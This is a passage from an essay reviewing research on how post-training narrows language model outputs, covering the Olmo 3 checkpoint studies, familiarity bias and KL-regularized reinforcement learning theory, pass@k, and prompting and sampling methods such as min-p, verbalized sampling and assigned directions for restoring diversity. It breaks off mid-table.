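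*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by his team there. The team had shared that work with Claude while using the model. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that the announcement understated how much people had guided the search.

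Anthropic responded that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to a New York Times report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. The pattern exists in nature, so two groups searching similar DNA data could find it independently. In that case the Copenhagen team would have been first, and Claude's finding would be P-creative but not H-creative in Boden's terms. It could still be new relative to the published literature.

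Dated drafts or laboratory notes from Copenhagen could show who found the pattern first. To establish whether Claude found it independently, an outside investigator would need the instructions Anthropic's scientists gave the agents, the search logs and records of Claude's training data.

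## Finding where in training diversity is lost

Tests on a finished model can show that it repeats itself, but not which stage of training made it do so. Some developers of open models release a checkpoint after every stage, so a researcher can give all of the checkpoints the same prompts, sample answers with the same settings and score them with the same metrics. The change in scores from one checkpoint to the next is an estimate of how the stage between them affected diversity.

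Two things complicate that estimate. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so it can only remove variety that is still there. Also, a base model continues text instead of following instructions, so its measured diversity depends on how the researcher gets it to answer.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues used this method on 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. They tested the base model and three lines of models trained from it. The Think line, which reasons in writing before it answers, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct line, which answers directly, went through the same three stages with different data. The developers trained the six RL-Zero models by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO.

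The 15 tasks covered summaries, programming, reasoning, factual questions, instructions, stories and questions on which people's values differ. Most tasks had 500 prompts, and each model answered every prompt 16 times. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' written reasoning, then scored only the final answers with EAD, mean embedding distance, a contradiction score and the Vendi Score.

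The table shows how much each stage changed the mean embedding distance, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The developers started the Instruct line from the Think line's fine-tuned checkpoint, which had kept only 38% of the base model's diversity. Instruct fine-tuning raised that to 62%, although it looks like a 38-point loss when the result is compared directly with the base model. The next two stages removed slightly more than the 24 points that Instruct fine-tuning had restored.

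Karouzos and colleagues think the training data explains the difference. Two related reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the 2.3 million answers in the Think line's fine-tuning data, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Their explanation is plausible, and the Instruct line's fine-tuned checkpoint produced more varied outputs than the Think line's on 13 of 15 tasks. However, the Instruct checkpoint also had more training and a different starting point. Fine-tuning the base model separately on each dataset would be a cleaner test.

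These averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO cut diversity by 63 points on CRUXEval, in which the model predicts a program's output, but raised it by 21 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Reinforcement learning then cut diversity on GSM8K by 37 points. On PRISM, which contains questions about contested values, both lines ended with 22% of the base model's diversity.

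The RL-Zero models kept most of their variety partly because training had changed them little. They solved 50–61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for the final Instruct model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, but preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to reduce diversity much, but these results don't show that it can produce a good assistant while preserving diversity.

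### Fewer wrong answers or fewer good ones

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers lose some unwanted variety. To separate this from the loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all the answers and once over only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. The distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085, so about 70% of the drop remains after excluding wrong answers. The table gives the same calculation for the final Think and Instruct models, next to the percentages Karouzos and colleagues state in their text.

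| Task | Share remaining, from the published averages | Share stated in the text |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 91–95% | 83% |
| Three mathematics tasks | 60–71% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62–65% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming problems) | about 10% | under 10% |

The two columns differ most on MBPP, but IFEval ranks highest and HumanEval lowest in both. On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among programs that didn't work. On IFEval, the models lost variety that a user might have wanted to keep, because it was among answers that followed the instructions.

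When a model's correct answers become less varied, sampling it repeatedly also helps less. On GSM8K, majority voting, which takes the most frequent of 16 sampled answers, raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so a fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On a set of algebra problems, an RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model with its reasoning switched off both solved about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for the other model.

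Voting made every model less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions. If a model's most frequent answer is wrong, voting makes the error more likely.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering was narrowing the Think models' answers. They began each response with an empty reasoning block, so the models had to answer directly. They concluded that diversity didn't recover and that training had built the loss into the models' weights.

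The claim that switching reasoning off never restores diversity is too strong, although most of the results support it. On PRISM, for example, the final Think model's embedding distance only rose from 0.091 to 0.102. But the distance rose substantially on all three summarisation tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, it doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. Some of that recovered variety was probably just poor summaries, because the share that a judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%.

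### Why studies blame different stages

Several results suggest that supervised fine-tuning reduces diversity. It caused most of the Think line's loss, and Parikh found that it did the most to make one-word answers conventional in the OLMo and Tülu models. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can either raise or lower diversity to bring it closer to the target, and that the fine-tuned model can be more or less varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

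Other results suggest that diversity is lost during preference optimization, though the stage that appears responsible sometimes depends on the metric. *Narrative Flattening* tested four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on continuing human-written stories. The researchers cut each story off at four points, between 40% and 90% of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. They then represented the style of each continuation as a vector and measured how widely the vectors spread.

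| Spread of style, *New Yorker* stories | Base | SFT | DPO and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across different stories, relative to human writing | 6.0 | 0.84 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Among continuations of the same opening, relative to the base model | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37–0.43 |

Most of the loss of diversity across different stories happened during supervised fine-tuning, while most of the loss among continuations of the same opening happened during DPO. Diversity among continuations measures mode collapse more directly, because it compares several answers to one prompt. Diversity across stories also reflects how far a model adapts its style to the story it is continuing.

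The base model's style varied six times as much as human writing, so some of the loss of variation across stories brought it closer to the human level. But later training also went past the human level in other respects. In continuations of *New Yorker* stories, the share of sentences with an emotional tone of conflict fell from 47% in the base model to 7.5% after the final stage, compared with about 20% in the human originals. Neutral sentences rose from 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the originals. Topic shifts from one sentence to the next also became more uniform in size. Their relative variation was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after supervised fine-tuning and 22% below after the last two stages.

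The tuned models also wrote in much the same style regardless of the text they were continuing. On a measure of stylistic distance between collections, human continuations from *The New Yorker* and from amateur fiction were up to 0.61 apart, while the final model's continuations of the same stories were at most 0.01 apart.

These figures don't cleanly separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from the effect of the prompt. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the tuned models received it in a chat format with an instruction to continue.

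### Preferences that are already in the base model

A third explanation is that the base model already favours the answers the assistant will repeat, and fine-tuning brings out that preference. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested this in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* using metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope.

One experiment fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 examples of how to write a metaphor. None of the 30 used any of the five topics or the comparisons that models usually make for them. The fine-tuned model still developed a favourite comparison for most of the topics, such as a river for time. It can't have learned these favourites from the 30 examples, so they probably came from the base model's original training.

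Fortier and colleagues then tried to change which comparisons the model used most by adding one metaphor per topic to the training data. When they added the comparison that was already most common, it appeared in 48–92% of the new model's metaphors, depending on the topic. When they added the sixth most common, it appeared in only 1–12%. The new model did not pick up any comparisons with food, which the original model had never produced. After training on one metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the new model still compared time to a river in 48% of its metaphors.

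The researchers concluded that fine-tuning can amplify a preference but not introduce one. Their results don't fully support this, because the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the data contained five to seven copies of it. Commercial fine-tuning datasets can contain millions of examples, which leaves far more room for repetition. In Parikh's checkpoints, an OLMo base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but its fine-tuned version did so in 27 of 198, which may be a new preference.

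Fortier and colleagues also tested three base models without any fine-tuning. When the prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the comparisons varied and included a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same prompt, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. The effect was weaker for other topics. For example, the most common comparison for hope made up only about a third of each model's answers.

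This is good evidence that a base model can have strong favourites before anyone tunes it to be an assistant. Those favourites may not have come from human writing, though, because recent training data may contain a lot of chatbot text, and the friendly opening may lead a base model to imitate chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to converge.

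The measured diversity of a base model therefore depends on the prompt, which complicates comparisons with later checkpoints. Llama 3.1 looks varied with a plain prompt, so fine-tuning appears to cause a large loss, but with the assistant-style prompt much of the narrowing is present before fine-tuning begins. A plain prompt can also overstate the base model's diversity, because some of its outputs may not answer the question. As Parikh notes, part of the change at supervised fine-tuning comes from the model learning to answer at all.

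The disagreement over whether supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization reduces diversity more has a different source. Both stages can reduce it, and how much each removes depends on the data and on how much diversity remains after the earlier stage. The Think line had little diversity left for DPO to remove after fine-tuning on narrow data, while DPO removed much more from the Instruct line.

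### How a taste for familiar text narrows answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, give a reason to expect a loss from preference training even if the training itself works perfectly. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If the people who compare a model's answers have this preference, the reward will depend partly on how typical an answer is:

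r(y) = u(y) + a ln p(y)

Here u(y) is the real quality of answer y, p(y) is the probability the base model assigns to it, and a is the weight raters put on familiarity. p(y) is a proxy for familiarity because the base model learned from a huge amount of ordinary text.

RLHF looks for a new distribution over answers, q, that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

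average of r(y) under q − b × KL(q, p)

where KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p(y)]. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and otherwise positive. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. Combining the two terms gives

−b × Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / (p(y) × exp(r(y)/b))]

Apart from a constant, this is −b times the KL divergence between q and a distribution proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/b). It is highest when the two are equal, so the best q is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/b). Substituting the formula for r turns the familiarity term into p(y) raised to the power a/b:

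q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + a/b) × exp(u(y)/b)

For equally good answers, the last factor is the same, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base probability and its exponent. The exponent is greater than 1 whenever raters favour familiar text.

Suppose a is twice b, so the exponent is 3, and three equally good answers have base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their cubes are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each cube by that total gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The inverse Simpson number falls from 2.6 to 1.6, with no gain in quality. This is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of one third.

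To check whether raters have this bias, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated weight on familiarity was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using probabilities from GLM 4.5.

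However, equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful, and the estimate would count some of the preference for it as bias. The estimated weights also can't be used directly in the formula, because *Verbalized Sampling* calculated them from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average per token, the exponent for a 100-token answer would be 1 + 0.57/(100b), so the size of the effect depends heavily on the penalty b. The exponent would be 1.06 when b is 0.1 and 6.7 when b is 0.001.

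The formula also predicts that a stronger penalty will preserve more diversity, since the exponent approaches 1 as b grows. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite in their summarisation experiment. Familiarity bias may well contribute to mode collapse, but it can't be the whole explanation. The bias doesn't directly explain losses at supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference judgments, unless the example answers come from models that already have it. The same paper proposes a prompt for recovering the lost variety, which the next section covers.

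### When the reward itself favours one answer

Reinforcement learning can favour a single answer even if raters have no taste for familiar text. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same optimum and compare the probabilities of two answers:

q(y₁)/q(y₂) = p(y₁)/p(y₂) × exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂))/b]

A small difference in reward can make the optimal model almost never give the lower-scoring answer. If b is 0.001 and two answers are equally likely in the base model, a reward difference of 0.01 makes the optimal model give the higher-scoring answer e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as often as the other.

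If two answers receive equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their ratio stays as it was in the base model. Equal rewards are common when a program marks answers as right or wrong. Suppose the base model uses one correct method nine times as often as another. The optimal model keeps that ratio, and changing the penalty won't make the rarer method relatively more common. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can produce a very concentrated model by optimizing its objective correctly.

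Some other researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence, which matters because KL(q, p) and KL(p, q) differ. The standard form, reverse KL, barely penalizes a model for omitting answers that the other distribution contains. Forward KL, which swaps the two distributions, penalizes omissions heavily. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also argue for other divergences in *The Choice of Divergence*.

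GX-Chen and colleagues argue that adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward differs from fitting a model with forward KL. When the penalty is weak and good answers earn equal rewards, the optimum tends to concentrate on one group of high-reward answers, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL. This doesn't necessarily contradict *Beyond Mode Collapse*, which goes further than reversing a penalty and trains the model to match a target distribution over a group of sampled answers.

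*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places the cause earlier, in the goal of maximising average reward. If ten answers are equally good, a model gets the same average reward whether it always gives one of them or gives all ten, so this goal does not preserve the other nine. In this account, the reward term causes the collapse, and the KL penalty only counteracts it.

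Olmo 3's developers used no KL penalty in the reinforcement learning stage. With b at zero, the formula no longer determines a single best distribution, so the theory of GX-Chen and colleagues can't predict which correct answers will survive. The same method raised diversity by 4 points in the Think line and cut it by 5 in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think line had already lost so much diversity that it could only regain some, but two lines are too few to establish this.

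### Solving a problem in many attempts

If reinforcement learning concentrates a model on a few methods, it might also make the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem independently succeeds with probability s, the model has a 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ chance of solving it within k attempts.

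Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern across several model families, sizes and training algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that the base models already contained the trained models' reasoning paths and could solve some problems that the trained models no longer could. In their view, reinforcement learning had made the models more reliable without giving them new ways to reason. Li and colleagues likewise say that this kind of training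 often lowers pass@k, even when it improves pass@1.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that avoids the loss of diversity. The method first uses repeated sampling to find problems at or beyond the limit of what the base model can solve. A teacher then provides guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model learns from it. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose above the base model's for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models.

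Training that includes reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model solves. This result doesn't directly refute Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning may have come from the teacher. Their findings, however, apply only to the training methods they tested and can't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general.

The Olmo 3 results show no consistent drop in pass@16, the share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts. In the Instruct line, the reinforcement learning stage raised first-attempt accuracy on algebra from 51% to 71%, while pass@16 stayed at about 81%. Pass@16 rose from 55% to 63% on geometry but fell from 85% to 76% on CRUXEval. The algebra result fits the view that training mainly makes a model more reliable, while the geometry result suggests that it can also help a model solve more problems within 16 attempts.

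However, sixteen attempts are too few to test the claim about large k. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 92% in 256. But with large k, some attempts will reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and a program that checks only the final answer will count them as correct. A higher pass@256 is better evidence of ability if someone has also checked the reasoning behind the rare successes.

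## Getting more varied outputs by prompting and sampling

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, but they can change its sampling settings and their prompts. Changing the settings is usually free, and rewording a prompt adds a few tokens. Planning a set of answers in advance costs more, and showing a model its earlier answers to avoid can nearly quadruple the cost. Many of these methods make text more varied, but the evidence that they produce more ideas is weaker because most studies measure embeddings rather than counting ideas.

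### Why a high temperature adds nonsense first

Suppose that at some point in a text, one token has a probability of 90%, nine good alternatives have 1% each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the last 1%. Sampling at temperature τ is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine good alternatives | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
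| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18% | 43% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% | 84% |

At a temperature of 1.5, nonsense is more than twice as likely as the nine good alternatives combined. Even at 1.2, if every step had the same probabilities as this one, about 58% of ten-token passages would contain nonsense.

Cut-offs such as top-p remove the least likely tokens before sampling. *Min-p* sampling sets the cut-off relative to the most likely token. With a setting of 0.2, it discards any token less than a fifth as likely as the top one. In the earlier example "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 44%, so min-p discards "that", at 8%, and keeps the other two words. If the top token had a probability of 95%, min-p would discard everything else.

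These rules work well only if good tokens rank above bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues tested this on 14 models in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). At a given point in a text, they forced the model to use each candidate token, let it finish the text by always picking the most likely next token, and had another model judge whether the result was valid. Good tokens turned up far down the ranking, mixed with bad ones. A strict cut-off therefore excludes some good tokens, and loosening it to include them also lets in bad ones. The losses multiply as the text gets longer. If a cut-off keeps 80% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only about 11% of the valid texts remain reachable.

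Banayeeanzade and colleagues describe this as poor calibration and distinguish how the model ranks tokens from how it distributes probability among them. Even when every valid token ranks above every invalid one, the model may put nearly all the probability on the first few. They prove that if probabilities fall geometrically down the ranking, changing the temperature alone can't preserve both validity and variety. As the required validity approaches 100%, the effective number of valid outputs falls to at most about 1/2ᵐ of the total, where m is the number of steps that offer a choice.

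One experiment estimated how much variety is lost by ranking tokens by probability. It restricted the first two tokens of each output to ones a judge had labelled valid, then compared this with ordinary sampling methods, each tuned for the most diversity it could reach with at least 80% of outputs valid. Mean embedding distance was 0.40 with the restriction, 0.33 for top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no cut-off. The model's distribution therefore included good alternatives, but ranking by probability didn't separate them from the bad ones.

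The problem varies by task. When Llama 3.1 8B was asked to name a random US state, a cut-off based only on the number of valid tokens at each step gave perfect validity and diversity. The model had ranked all the valid tokens above the invalid ones, but the usual rules put the cut-off in the wrong place.

### Whether min-p increases diversity

Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling on their open-ended requests, found that the responses were still very similar, and concluded that developers would need to preserve diversity in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reject that conclusion. The failure of one sampling method doesn't show that prompting would fail, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test any change to training.

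Schaeffer and colleagues also doubt that min-p increases diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), an earlier critique with the same lead author, reanalysed human ratings that min-p's inventors had collected and released. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' summary, the inventors had omitted a third of the scores, and the full set showed no advantage for min-p over ordinary or top-p sampling in quality, diversity or the trade-off between them. The inventors then added a second human study and took it as confirmation, but the reanalysis found no advantage there either.

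The same researcher led both critiques, so separate evidence is useful. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that min-p scored slightly higher than top-p, but the 0.04 gap is small next to the reported spread of about 0.13 in each score, and the simpler top-k scored higher than both. Min-p may help a little with careful tuning, but none of these results shows that it produces more ideas.

### Rewording the request

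Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether a different prompt would do better. They asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics in six wordings, and collected 50 responses for each combination, or 54,000 in total. The baseline prompt was "Write a metaphor about" followed by the topic. In the other five, they asked for a creative metaphor, asked for an original one without clichés, suggested drawing on an unexpected domain, cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery, or told it to avoid whatever most language models would write.

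All five raised *effective rank*, which measures how many directions a set of embeddings spreads out in. Like the effective numbers described earlier, it is the exponential of an entropy, but it is calculated from the proportion of the total variation along each direction. For example, variation spread equally over ten perpendicular directions gives an effective rank of 10. The poet persona had the largest effect, raising the average effective rank from 43.7 to 120.2 for the pooled responses and from 17.4 to 28.9 within single models.

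The number of ideas hardly changed. When a language model sorted the responses by core idea, the effective number of ideas was 3.34 for the baseline and 3.99 for the poet persona, a difference that chance could easily produce across 12 topics.

Both results can hold because effective rank measures how many directions the embeddings vary in, not how many ideas the responses contain or how far apart they are. Twenty metaphors that compare time to a river might mention different details, such as silt, a ferry or a flooded town. Each detail moves the embedding in its own direction, but the comparison stays the same. Effective rank can therefore be misleading. In the baseline responses, time was the least varied of the 12 topics by average similarity within each model, but the second most varied by effective rank.

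The reworded prompts changed more than surface details, though. Among responses that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and those responses may have contained new ideas, confused ones or none at all. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether the rewording lowered quality. A persona is worth trying because it takes almost no effort, but a higher embedding score isn't enough reason to keep it.

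### Asking for several answers at once

A model that gives the same answer in ten separate conversations will seldom repeat it ten times in one list. Zhang and colleagues built *Verbalized Sampling* on this behaviour. Their method also asks the model for the probability of each answer:

1. Ask for several answers, usually five, with a probability for each.
2. Have a program draw one answer from the list, either in proportion to the stated probabilities or with equal chances.
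3. Start a new conversation and repeat until there are enough answers.

Someone who wants a pool of ideas can skip the draw and keep the whole list, as the researchers did in their writing experiments. A prompt of this kind might read:

> Write five metaphors about time and state how probable each one is. Pick them at random from your less likely answers, all with probabilities under 0.10.

Lowering the threshold in the last sentence increases diversity. The researchers' explanation is that preference training, which favours familiar text, makes a model give the most typical response to whatever the prompt requests. A request for one joke would therefore produce a familiar joke, while a request for a distribution of jokes would produce several different ones.

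Zhang and colleagues report that Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as ordinary prompting in creative writing, measured by mean embedding distance. They also tested the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on poems after each stage of post-training. The base model's diversity score was 45.4%. After DPO, the score was 10.8% with ordinary prompting and about 30%, or two-thirds of the base model's, with Verbalized Sampling. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from the method as smaller ones. The simplest version of the prompt lowered quality somewhat, as scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but less in larger models. All the models are from 2025 or earlier.

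Human ratings help to separate the effect of the probabilities from the effect of asking for a list. Raters scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

The list alone accounts for more than 90% of the gain for jokes, but almost all of the gain for stories comes from adding the probabilities. The effect of the probabilities therefore seems to depend on the task, so a plain list is the right comparison for testing the method.

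Lists work best when the number of valid answers is limited. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the best single model covered 96.9% of the correct answers to simple questions, such as naming a country in North America. Asking for all the answers in one prompt also gave more variety than asking for one or two at a time. However, Zhang and colleagues saw quality fall when they requested too many answers in one call.

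A list can also hide repetition between conversations. Suppose a model returns the same five completely different jokes in each of six conversations. Of the 435 possible pairs among the 30 jokes, 360 consist of different jokes, so the mean pairwise distance is high, at 0.83, even though there are only five distinct jokes. A team that reads all 30 will notice the repetition, but 30 users who each receive one joke won't, so a developer serving many users should measure how often answers recur across conversations.

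### What the stated probabilities mean

A model that states a probability of 0.08 for an answer may give that answer in more or fewer than 8% of conversations. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with a probability of 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

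That description was easy because the prompt had already supplied the numbers, so survey questions are a better test. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from American opinion surveys and compared GPT-4o's answers with the real ones using *total variation distance*, the share of responses that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Having the model answer as 100 different people gave a distance of 0.46. Asking it once for the distribution of opinion gave 0.22, and Verbalized Sampling did about as well. Some of the published survey results may have been in GPT-4o's training data, which would make its descriptions more accurate than they would be on new questions.

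Stated probabilities can therefore carry information about the world. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet stated for US states, averaged over ten trials, were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text. But stated probabilities describe how common an answer is among people or in text, not how often the model gives it. They are also approximate, and *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that language models are poorly calibrated with numbers.

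It is unclear what population the probability of a joke or a research idea would refer to. Asking for probabilities may still help by leading the model to include less obvious answers, but a value of 0.02 is not evidence that an idea is rare. The values also can't be used directly as a distribution, because five answers with probabilities under 0.10 add up to less than 0.5. A program has to rescale them before drawing.

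Random draws should happen outside the model. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it picked 37 in 52%. Walking the model through a sampling procedure step by step didn't help, because the procedure needed a random number and the model supplied a predictable one.

### Giving each answer a different starting point

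A program can supply the randomness by changing the prompt from one call to the next. Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and varied the phrasing of their survey questions, which reduced the error by 21% at no extra cost. According to *Forty Shades of Blue*, String Seed of Thought uses random strings for the same purpose. But these strings are unrelated to the task, so a starting point that suggests where to look may be more useful.

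In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write short stories, slogans and alternative uses for objects. They used each method to generate 150 answers to each of 12 prompts. In the method that used the least compute, they told the model to make its answer stand out from others it might give to the same task. In a stronger method, they first had the model propose five broad directions in a single call, then generated 30 answers for each direction. In the methods that used the most compute, they generated a full set of answers, then showed some of them to the model and asked for something different.

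These were the results for GPT-5.4, relative to ordinary prompting. The second and third methods also included an instruction to be different.

| Method | Gain in mean pairwise distance | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an answer that stands out | 0.04 | 1.1 times |
| Assign five planned directions | 0.17 | 1.6 times |
| Show three earlier answers to avoid | 0.17 | 3.7 times |

The planned directions matched the best of the expensive methods at less than half the cost. They produced the largest gains of any method with the other two models. Automatic quality scores stayed level or rose, but no people rated the outputs.

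When every call included the same three representative answers to avoid, the new answers covered fewer regions of the embedding space than when each call included a different group. Calls that have to avoid the same answers may all produce the same replacement, as happened when the models in the census replaced apple with durian.

Assigning directions raises embedding distance partly because a story about a rescue and one about a betrayal use different words. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't count ideas, and a model could still give one answer most of the time within each direction. Five common answers would be an improvement on one, but a user who wants fifty ideas will need more directions, or directions from a source other than the same model. Teams of research agents can use starting points in the same way.

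### Using several models

Models differ somewhat in the answers they give most often, so pooling their answers should add variety. Liu and colleagues tested this with 18 open models and a budget of 50 answers per prompt. Their score, *diversity coverage*, is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the total for 50 distinct answers of the highest possible quality.

On real user requests, the best single model scored 23.8%. Splitting the budget between the two best models raised the score to 25.6%, but lowered it from 47.0% to 45.6% on a second set of prompts that researchers wrote by hand. The second model adds different answers, but the first then has only half the budget.

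Choosing the best model for each request would have scored 33.0%. That figure is somewhat too high, because the highest of 18 noisy scores partly reflects luck. Choosing this way also requires running every model first, so Liu and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict the best model from the request alone. The classifier reached 26.3%, but its gain on the handwritten prompts wasn't statistically significant.

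Choosing models at random scored only 18.1%, so adding a weak model to a pool can make results worse overall. Someone who already has access to two strong models can easily try both, but building a system to choose among many is harder to justify for a gain of a few points.

### Changing the subject in a base model

Base models usually produce more varied text than assistants but are harder to direct. In *Interrupting the Loop*, Ono Filho (2026) had base models write without a task. Each run began with one sentence and continued for 4,500 tokens. Without intervention, the models soon fell into loops, such as repeating "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens.

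Penalizing recently used tokens made the output more surprising, and so did having a program insert a new opening, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", every few hundred tokens. Claude Opus 5 rated the surprise of short passages from the main model at 0.45 out of 10 with neither change, 1.60 with the penalty and 3.02 with both. A paragraph break without a new subject had no detectable effect.

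Part of the apparent gain was an artefact of copying. The program rotated through four openings, and when one was repeated, the model often copied its earlier continuation. When the program changed the subject every 150 or 300 tokens, 65–80% of the passages were mostly copies. The judge saw only the preceding 600 tokens, so it often treated copies as new. Among fresh passages, changing the subject every 150 tokens still raised surprise by 1.19 points over the penalty alone, but the gain for connecting distant ideas fell from 2.37 points to 0.71.

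Erasing all the earlier text except the first sentence at each change of subject worked at least as well as keeping it. The benefit therefore seems to come from starting again somewhere new, much as with assigned directions, rather than from a long train of thought. None of the runs produced a coherent long document. On a problem with checkable solutions, packing items into as few bins as possible, the interruptions produced three to four times as many distinct valid methods, but the best was no better than the best found without interruptions. This makes the technique more useful for generating many candidates to test than for finding a single excellent solution.

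### Prompt, model and chance

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, estimated how much each of these matters. They asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and 100 repetitions, which gave 12,000 responses. An automated system scored the originality of every idea, and the researchers averaged the scores within each response. They then divided the variation between responses among its sources:

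| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
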